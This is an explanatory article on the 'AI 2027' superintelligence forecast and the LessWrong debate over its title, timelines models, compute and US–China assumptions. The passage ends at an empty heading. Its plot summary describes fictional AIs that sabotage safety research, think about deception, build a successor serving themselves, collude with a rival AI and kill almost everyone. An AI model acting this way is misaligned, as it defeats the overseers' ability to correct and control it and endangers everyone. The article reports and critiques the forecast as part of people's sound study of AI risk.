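# The LessWrong launch-thread debate over the "AI 2027" superintelligence scenario

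## The scenario and the discussion of it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to write software, then to do AI research, and by the end of 2027 to outperform the best humans at every cognitive task, a level the authors call superintelligence. Near the end, the story splits into one branch in which AI kills almost everyone and another in which humans keep control. The authors published it on its own website on 3 April 2025 and posted it the same day to LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. The LessWrong post was titled "AI 2027: What Superintelligence Looks Like". Readers began criticizing it in the comments at once, and the authors replied.

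Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. The LessWrong post lists a sixth name, Jonas Vollmer.

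"AI 2027" is a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. He had meant the earlier piece to continue up to and beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) but, as he told readers of the new post, he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, he had correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. For the sequel he had a team, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and repeated the process.

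Kokotajlo copied only the first half of the scenario into the LessWrong post, sent readers to the website for the rest, and asked for comments. The team invited opposition by offering bets to people who disagreed and promising thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. It reasoned that if both sides made concrete public predictions, anyone could check years later who had been right.

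### The plot

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They can order a burrito but fail at many tasks, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents do better. Late in the year OpenBrain, an AI company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research and builds data centres that can train a model with about 500 times the computation used for GPT-4.

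By early 2026, OpenBrain is using its model Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. "AI 2027" calls this an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that the company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. That week includes time spent waiting for experiments to run, so an assistant that makes programmers five times faster at writing code does not produce a multiplier of five.

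The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, the methods that get more ability out of the same computing power (compute). *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growing compute, so a multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by about a quarter, provided that compute grows as before. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers. If they halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, a multiplier of 100 would mean the cost halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would reach them after 18 to 37 days. How far a very large multiplier carries research therefore depends on how much is left to discover.

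During 2026, China's government pools its AI companies' research around the strongest of them, the fictional DeepCent. In America, a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, the stock market rises 30 per cent, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. The authors warn that their forecast becomes much less certain after 2026, because up to then they mostly extrapolated existing trends, and from 2027 AI itself affects the rate of progress.

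In January 2027 OpenBrain's Agent-2 never stops training and triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and the company keeps it in-house. In February Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in 25 pieces in under two hours. Agent-3 follows in March and is a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does all the coding work of the company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply.

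Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher, arrives in September. Its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain meant to give it, and the company finds evidence of this but no proof. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when "noise" is added to the model, which suggests it had been quietly sabotaging the work, and probes of its internal activity keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

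In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4, now running as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. This successor, Agent-5, wins officials' trust with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying done extremely well. "AI 2027" describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 Agent-5 strikes a secret bargain with DeepCent's AI, and each persuades its own government to automate weapons production. By the end of the year, factories produce a million robots a month. Eventually the AIs kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain locks the memory shared by Agent-4's copies, returns to weaker systems that its researchers can understand better, and works up from there to a superintelligence that stays under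 human control.

### What the authors claimed, and the quarrel over the title

The authors presented the scenario as a prediction. They wrote that their aim was accuracy and that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation". They did not endorse many of the choices made in either ending, though they thought slowing down was better than racing. Fifteen months later, in July 2026, the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By then the scenario had readers well beyond LessWrong, and Axios noted that Vice President JD Vance had read it.

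The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they put the odds at even, were later. The most likely year, or mode, can differ from the median in this way when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives 5 per cent to 2026, 25 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 per cent thinly over the decades after that. This person thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but sees only a 30 per cent chance of arrival by the end of it, and the total probability does not pass 50 per cent until 2029. Real forecasts had the same shape that spring. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* reproduced graphs from two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, on which AGI was most likely around the end of 2027 but the median was 2031.

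Eight days after the launch, the LessWrong user Randaly (2025) called the scenario's title "very odd" in *Comments on "AI 2027"*. Randaly wrote that the authors did not believe the date in the title, since they gave median dates of 2028, 2030 or 2033 for a superhuman coder. By the authors' own beliefs, Randaly argued, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed."

Lifland replied in the same discussion that two of those three figures were other people's. The 2033 median came from FutureSearch, a forecasting group, and the 2028 median from Nikola Jurkovic. Both had contributed to the timelines forecast behind the scenario but had not written the scenario itself. That leaves 2030 as Lifland's own. Kokotajlo's median was early 2028, and he gave a superhuman coder by 2027 a nearly 50 per cent chance. For the authors as a group, including Larsen, Dean and Alexander, Lifland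 gave a mode of roughly 2027 and a probability of at least about 20 per cent by then.

He also explained why the team kept the 2027 date. When work began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. Kokotajlo later pushed it back, but by then the team had spent more than a year on the project, changing the story would have taken much more work, and 2027 seemed to them about as defensible as 2028. Lifland sympathised with the worry about credibility and conceded that perhaps they should have lengthened the story.

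Randaly also complained that "AI 2027" told a single confident story that its authors did not think especially likely. When Lifland pointed to the caveats throughout the text, Randaly replaced "confident" with "precise". Vladimir_Nesov defended the precision, arguing that a detailed story has parts that readers can reuse when they think about other futures.

Lifland had the stronger case on the facts, but Randaly was right about the impression the title would leave. A reader who took 2027 as the authors' expected date would have been off by a few months for Kokotajlo and about three years for Lifland. The website's introduction did little to prevent this mistake, since it described the story as the authors' "best guess". On 22 November 2025 they added a note there explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

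Kokotajlo responded to criticism of the title in a later LessWrong discussion, after another critic accused the team of trading credibility for attention. He was fairly confident that they would have picked another name if that critic, whom they had interviewed early on, had objected before the launch. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", an echo of the 2021 post. Looking back, he thought that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the published title. He had used that phrase as a subtitle on LessWrong, but one reader objected that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe superintelligence.

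The most likely date is not the same as the most likely story. Asked in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, how to read the scenario, Lifland said that the team wanted it "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole scenario comes true as written. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a further problem with repeatedly choosing the likeliest next step. Delays are lopsided because they can overrun by years but cannot be shorter than zero. For example, two steps might each take one year on average, with shorter waits always likelier than longer ones, as in radioactive decay. A story that gives each step its likeliest duration would have both finish in no time, but their likeliest total is one year. A story built this way will tend to move too fast. One of the authors replied that "mode"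 had referred only to their forecasts of when AI would arrive.

According to the LessWrong version of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, nobody associated with the project, except perhaps Jurkovic, expected events to move as quickly as the scenario depicted. One person replied that their median date for AGI was the second half of 2028, but that the scenario's sequence of capabilities was still close to the timeline they considered most likely.

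### Where the commenters stood

In the launch thread, the authors defended the overall course of the story but accepted some criticisms of its details. A programmer objected that the coding agents of April 2025 were useless on real codebases, and an author conceded that the scenario had perhaps made them too capable at the start. Peter Johnson reported that current AI capabilities had little effect on the dates the model produced. After a call with Johnson, the author who had been defending the model drew up a list of changes to it.

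Many readers found the story broadly plausible, and several wrote that it had shifted their views or frightened them. The moderator who curated the post, which on LessWrong means recommending it to the whole readership, gave the most careful statement of this position. This moderator had some ties to the project, having played in one of its wargames and belonging to Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong and had worked on the scenario's website. The moderator saw a central question in whether one can simply extend present trends or whether AGI requires some unrelated advance. The moderator leaned towards the trends continuing and the obvious approaches basically working, but put only a little over 50 per cent on it and thought a lower figure reasonable. Because the odds were so close, the moderator suggested that people who expected slow progress might spend the next year or so on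 plans that would help if AI came soon, and return to their longer projects if progress had stalled by then.

Commenters who doubted that language models lead to AGI mostly objected to the step from coding to research. One argued that faster coding cannot speed up research much, because good engineers can already implement a well-specified idea in hours. In this commenter's view, the hard part is finding good ideas and the exact form in which they work, and language models were bad at both. Even so, the commenter would not put the chance of such rapid development below 10 per cent. Another reported that most of the machine-learning researchers they had met at conferences were also sceptical, and suspected that two or three major scientific problems still stood in the way.

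Other commenters disputed what people and governments do in the story rather than its speed. One called it a "dealbreaker" that the government learns slowly about the most powerful technology ever built. Another asked why China, so far behind in chips, would not blockade Taiwan immediately. The moderator thought that offering exactly two endings came across as a rhetorical device, in which readers must change their ways or end up in the doomed branch, and wished for a third scenario based on a different worry. Another reader asked for a good ending made up of actions the authors would actually recommend, and one author replied that they had tried to write one.

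## When AI would automate coding and how fast superintelligence would follow

In the scenario, AI research speeds up sharply once AI can do a company's coding, so most of the later dates depend on when the first superhuman coder arrives. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement published with the story, defines this milestone by the number and speed of the AI agents a company can run on 5 per cent of its compute. There must be 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers, and each must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents do not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

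### The two timelines models

The simpler model extends a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had published in March 2025. METR timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and checked which of the tasks AI models could complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three and a half months since 2024. They settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 months.

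They then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic said a month and a half of work. Lifland said ten years of work, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real ones and the people METR timed were not the very best. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that would take until spring 2031.

Two assumptions brought the date forward. The first was that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. Lifland gave this a 45 per cent chance and Jurkovic 40 per cent. They argued that the trend had recently sped up and that, at least for people, moving from one-month to two-month projects takes less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. With superexponential growth, the same 16 doublings would end in spring 2028. The second assumption was that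 AI would help with AI research along the way, with the progress multiplier climbing to 8.5 in Lifland's central estimate by the time the superhuman coder arrived. After small adjustments for cost, speed and the lead that unreleased models have over public ones, Lifland's median was August 2027.

The "benchmarks and gaps" model, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR gave people up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which had AI reaching about the level of the best humans in 2026, and then adjusted the date by judgment. They listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland allowed 18 months for reaching month-long projects, 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback,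 3 for juggling several projects and learning a company's own work combined, 7 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. These central estimates total about three and a half years. The simulation then shortened that time to account for AI speeding up research. Lifland's median was December 2028. The FutureSearch forecasters, who allowed 18 months for the feedback gap alone, got 2032.

### Whether the trend would hold

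The commenter DAL objected that straight lines on graphs usually bend. The forecast allowed for some bending by including a 10 per cent chance that doublings would slow down and by halving the growth of compute from 2029. Jonas Hallgren and Cole Wyeth doubted the forecast because they thought current models lacked long-horizon reasoning, the ability to keep a long piece of work on course.

Wyeth backed this scepticism with a $100 bet. Kokotajlo wanted a disagreement that could be settled sooner, so he asked Wyeth what he expected over the next one to three years. Otherwise, he said, the scenario would prove partly right and partly wrong, and both of them would be tempted to feel vindicated. Wyeth predicted no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. Kokotajlo then asked whether METR's time horizons would level off within a year or grow at least fourfold. Wyeth expected them to level off, and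 was more confident that they would not grow sixteenfold in two years. Kokotajlo said his timelines would lengthen significantly if the trend faltered, and Wyeth said that if it continued, that would be a reason to worry that AGI was near.

On this measure Kokotajlo has done much better. In spring 2026 the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That is a six- to eightfold increase in a year and a sixteenfold increase in at most 18 months.

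But another commenter had told Kokotajlo that continued growth would not change their mind. They could easily imagine a model passing METR's eight-hour tests within 21 months, but they doubted that it could do a software engineer's work for a day, even with the information on the engineer's computer. They expected benchmark horizons to rise while performance on real jobs lagged further and further behind. Unlike Wyeth's objection, this one could not be disproved by METR's graph, only by how models perform in a workplace.

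Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later acknowledged part of the problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that it was unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and one based on revenue.

### How much the assumptions decided

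Peter Johnson's complaint that current AI abilities hardly affected the forecast rests on how the doubling times add up. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches every time horizon, however long, in under four years.

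Johnson compared a starting horizon of 15 milliseconds with one of four hours. They are about 20 doublings apart, so if each doubling took a constant 4.5 months, the weaker AI would take 90 months longer to replace programmers. With shrinking doubling times and Lifland's ten-year requirement, it would take only about 11 months longer. Under those assumptions, an AI with a 15-millisecond horizon, which could do nothing useful, would be less than four years from replacing programmers. The curve with shrinking doubling times had only 40 to 45 per cent of the weight, but it produced most of the early dates and so largely determined the median.

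Lifland replied that the medians in Johnson's chart ran from 2027 to 2035, which he considered very different results. He agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. He had chosen the probability of superexponential growth with 2025's models in mind, and would have chosen a much lower one for weaker AI. He was "very open to the criticism" that the assumption needed more prominence. It appeared in a table and in an expandable note to the scenario, but not in the forecast's summary.

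Johnson also accused "AI 2027" of counting evidence twice. It took the recent acceleration in METR's trend as a sign of superexponential growth, but it also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the acceleration by itself. Lifland answered that long tasks might need fewer new skills than expected and that, as a separate process, research might also move faster. Both could be true, but Johnson was right that one observed speedup cannot fully support both.

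They also argued about how much the assumed speedups from AI help mattered. Johnson told Lifland that an engaged reader would not realise how far they dominated both models. Another commenter doubted that they made a huge difference, and guessed in advance that removing them would move Lifland's median from about 2029 to about 2031. Without them, the code gave a median of March 2031. Johnson posted charts of the simpler model with and without the speedups, and called them "extremely determinate of the results". Lifland asked whether the complaint was that the speedups mattered so much or that the authors had explained them badly, and offered to make the important parameters easier to see.

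The two-year difference separated a median close to the story's date from one well after it. Johnson also objected that several parameters contained speedups that nobody could assess one at a time, because they all rested on the same intuition that AI improves AI research in a virtuous circle. Johnson thought the gaps model consisted of guesses about calendar time and did not extrapolate a trend at all.

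Lifland argued that any forecast covering all the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that publishing them in a model lets other people see and attack the reasoning. One commenter accepted this but objected to the precision. The commenter said that a forecaster with no reason to prefer a median of 40 over one of 50 should report the whole range, especially on a subject where people have rarely had their intuitions corrected by events.

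The later corrections mostly supported Johnson's criticisms. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. The time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the gaps model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change came from better accounting for diminishing returns to research effort. In December Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that had exaggerated the speedups before the superhuman coder milestone. In their example, the multiplier halfway to that milestone should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The bug had moved the median by about nine months.

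titotal, a computational physicist, published a much longer critique in 2025, arguing that the superexponential curve had almost no evidence behind it and that a graph the authors had shared did not match their own model. Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth. He maintained that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility, with a chance above 10 per cent even if the trend had no superexponential growth of its own.

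### From coding to superintelligence

Correctly predicting when AI will automate coding would still leave open how fast superintelligence would follow. The commenter p.b. objected that ideas, not coding, limit the pace of AI research. If writing code takes up a fifth of a research project, making it instantaneous would speed up the project by only a quarter.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) as the median researcher at a leading company. The scenario's fast takeoff relied on this guess about how coding ability and research taste would develop together.

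The authors' next model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), made research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, a separate stage. It first predicts an automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then predicts a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human's, and after that superintelligence. The pace depends on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability can take less time than the last without extra compute. If not, the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute.

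Using this model, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the automated coder, and 60 per cent within three years. In the scenario, this takes less than a year, from March to the end of 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this interval was about one year and Lifland's about two. So p.b.'s bottleneck had become one of the main things the authors were trying to estimate.

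Another commenter, faul_sname, discussed data efficiency (how much an AI learns from a given amount of data) with Kokotajlo. It matters for research taste because large experiments are expensive, so a researcher has to learn from only a few. Kokotajlo generally dismissed supposed limits to current methods because he had seen them overcome for ten years. But in December 2025 he named data efficiency and the ability to keep learning while in use as two limits that seemed especially plausible to him. He thought that progress so far might have covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but also that human level might be only a few years away, and said he did not know.

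### The forecasts against the record

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They revised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real problems in software projects. In the scenario, scores rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

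Time horizons kept pace with a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived on the scenario's schedule. They grew at only 66 per cent of the rate in the graph the authors originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Because most readers had seen it, the trend looked further behind the scenario than it was.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
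|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Early 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The authors moved their dates later during 2025, mainly because they had changed their model. The December version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point, the part of the forecast Johnson had singled out. In early 2026 the authors moved the dates earlier again in response to new evidence. Time horizons were doubling faster than they had estimated, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

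The November revision was larger than the table suggests, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the revision. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

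Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

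Much depends on a single METR assessment of one company, Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The main measurement, a 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

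If METR's estimate holds, it counts against the commenter's engineer's chair argument, because AI could hardly have sped up Anthropic's research this much without doing real work there. It also weakens p.b.'s objection, since the speedup came before AI could match the best human researchers. Lifland and colleagues found that in a typical run of the model that fitted METR's estimate, AI had reached only the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Their 2027 date requires AI to match the best researchers within little more than a year.

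## Chips, China and governments

OpenBrain needs ever more chips, and a government that lets it carry on, for AI research to speed up as the scenario describes. The plot also depends on a rival close enough to make stopping look dangerous. In the scenario's mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. It stays in the race by pooling its research and stealing Agent-2.

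### Why a poorer rival stays close

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives America five times China's compute but puts China only three to six months behind. The lead depends on how much compute a single project can use, and both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute and uses some of it for other things. OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1. In the scenario, China controls 15 per cent of the world total by this later estimate and puts 10 of those 15 points into one national effort, which would give DeepCent at least as much compute as OpenAI. During 2027, DeepCent's main site grows to the equivalent of five million of Nvidia's H100 chips and draws four gigawatts of power.

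China had the parts for something similar on a smaller scale. According to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, Huawei could assemble 1.1 million of its Ascend 910C chips, with about as much combined computing power as 350,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Combined into a single training system, they would have matched the Stargate project's site at Abilene, Texas, due for completion in summer 2026. But Huawei was much more likely to sell them piecemeal.

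Kokotajlo takes the theft seriously because, he says, security experts at leading AI companies have told him that Chinese spies have probably already got in and could take anything they really wanted.

### Whether the chips would arrive in time

In the comments on *AI 2027*, Vladimir_Nesov checked the scenario's training runs against Nvidia's release schedule. Companies were starting to install Blackwell chips in 2025 and would probably not train on the next generation, Rubin, until 2027. Nesov expected a Rubin rack to be about twice as fast as a Blackwell rack, with denser transistors contributing a factor of 1.4 and higher clock speeds perhaps another 1.4. Nesov estimated that the largest training runs would use at most about 10²⁸ operations in late 2026, and that this limit would be between 1 and 4 × 10²⁸ in late 2027.

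These totals are close to those in the scenario, where an early version of Agent-2 uses 10²⁸ operations in late 2026. But Nesov expected companies to spend months below the scenario's curve while they built data centres for the new chips. They also had a reason not to rush, because Rubin Ultra, due about a year after Rubin, would double both the number of processors on each chip and the number of chips in each rack.

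The team member responsible for the compute forecast agreed with most of this, and had written the forecast before hearing about Rubin Ultra. The forecast also allowed for OpenBrain's urgent demand, by late 2027, for chips to run experiments and its automated researchers, which Nvidia's schedule could not show.

The Abilene site provides a rough check on the scenario's early timeline. Nesov estimated that 500,000 Blackwell chips could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the scenario's figure for Agent-1. OpenBrain is using Agent-1 by early 2026, but Abilene was not due to be finished until that summer. If this one site is a fair guide, real hardware was about half a year behind the scenario.

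Paragox doubted that even the forecast compute would be enough. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. Paragox thought the truly bitter lesson was that hardware matters more than algorithms of any kind. If companies have 100 to 1,000 times today's compute by 2030 and still lack an AI that can transform chipmaking or robotics, Paragox argued, they will have to wait about a decade for the chip industry to find a successor to silicon. Paragox cited OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which probably improved at predicting text by as much as its extra compute implied but did not come correspondingly closer to AGI.

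Alexander answered this kind of objection in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, and noted that the scenario credits algorithms with half of recent AI progress.

Peter Johnson, the critic of the timelines model, disputed that half. The AI 2027 assumption implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 4.6 a year. Johnson offered to bet $5,000 that no new model would match Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, with compute savings of even 3.5-fold a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered DeepSeek-V3 as a counterexample to Johnson's general claim, since it was better than GPT-4 and had used about a sixth of the compute. Johnson replied that at 3.5-fold a year, the compute should have fallen to a ninth in the 1.75 years between the two models.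 At the AI 2027 rate, it should have fallen to about a fourteenth.

Lifland did not want the bet on those terms because, he said, much algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same or more compute, which Johnson's test would miss. He had a point, because DeepSeek-V3 surpassed GPT-4. But Johnson was also right that such progress makes the assumed rate harder to check. METR's later work at Anthropic favours Alexander over Paragox, since METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI's help with research.

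### Tariffs and money

President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the day before the launch. Noosphere89 asked whether they would delay AI, since the 32 per cent tariff on Taiwan exempted semiconductors but seemed to cover finished AI processors. Greenblatt estimated a delay of only one to two months because compute was growing so quickly. In the scenario, it grows about tenfold a year, so it grows by a factor of 1.32 in about 1.4 months (12 × log₁₀(1.32)). If companies instead bought 32 per cent fewer chips, they would fall two months behind.

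The reply was that tariffs might cause a recession and reduce overall investment in AI. Greenblatt observed that this could happen with or without a tariff on AI chips. One commenter expected a recession to slow AI progress for at least a year and possibly four or five. Another asked where the money would come from in any case. In the scenario, data-centre spending exceeds $800 billion a year by July 2027, about 60 per cent more than the combined annual profits of America's seven largest technology companies in 2025. One of the scenario's authors answered this commenter's doubts about the AIs' abilities but not the question about money.

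In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman ranked data-centre construction among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Greenblatt's estimate that tariffs would have a small direct effect has therefore held up better than the fear of a recession.

### Whether China would overtake America

Rahulxyz applied the trend extrapolation in "AI 2027" to China, estimating that it had gone from five years behind America to about three months behind in two years. Continuing the trend would put China ahead by 2026, and Rahulxyz gave this at least even odds. The reply was that a Chinese lead after 2026 was possible but not probable, because China had much less compute and had benefited from catch-up growth.

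The trend is a poor guide here because the answer depends on how one extrapolates it. If the gap shrinks by the same number of months each year, a fall from 60 months to 3 in two years puts China ahead within about six weeks of the comment. If it shrinks by the same proportion each year, China never gets ahead.

A follower may also stall just behind the leader because some methods of catching up are less useful for overtaking. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up. It can copy the leaders' innovations or train on data their models generate, but these mainly help it catch up. To overtake, it has to improve its algorithms and data faster than the richer labs do. Being close does make it easier to overtake later.

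By December 2026 the gap was about as large as the authors had expected. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true gap may be larger.

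Chinese companies got this close without merging their research. In November 2026 Alibaba was still launching its own flagship model to compete with Moonshot's and the Americans'. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which a count of chips inside China would not include.

The American government has now moved to restrict this. Since 19 November 2026, American companies and others have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*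 (November 2026). Anthropic has warned that China could overtake America in 2028 with the help of American compute, though Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and stands to gain from such restrictions. If the rule works, the three-month gap will probably widen.

ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* expects China to match the quality of America's individual models for now, but expects America to have about ten times the compute. America could therefore run about ten times as many AI workers, including AI researchers. That advantage would matter in the scenario even if the two countries' models were equally good, because hundreds of thousands of AI copies do the research.

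### The case for a blockade

Julian Bradshaw argued that because China is short of chips, its leaders should probably blockade Taiwan at once if they believed the scenario. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and Bradshaw saw no other way to even out access to chips within a few years. Chinese leaders would have to weigh the risk of war against the chance that AI would take long enough for China's own chip industry to catch up. Bradshaw feared that war would come before AIs could negotiate a way out, as they do in the story, and wanted AI safety researchers to put more work into practical ways for countries to cooperate.

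The replies to Bradshaw turned to wars between superintelligences, and none of the authors answered the point about a blockade. Another reader later asked why China would not invade Taiwan, especially since 2027 is the centenary of the People's Liberation Army. The danger to Taiwan does not depend on AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes special invasion barges, landing exercises with civilian ferries and increasingly frequent manoeuvres around the island that could quickly become a full blockade.

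A blockade would narrow the gap between America and China less than Bradshaw supposed. It would stop new chips from reaching America, but American companies would keep the ones they had. China would also lose supplies, since Huawei had obtained the processors for its 910C chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries and had imported the memory as well. Bradshaw's argument is still fairly strong, because when compute grows tenfold a year, the chips a country already has soon matter much less than the ones it expects to receive. China had not blockaded Taiwan by December 2026, but this is weak evidence against the argument, which was about what leaders would do if they expected superintelligence within a few years.

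### How much Washington would know

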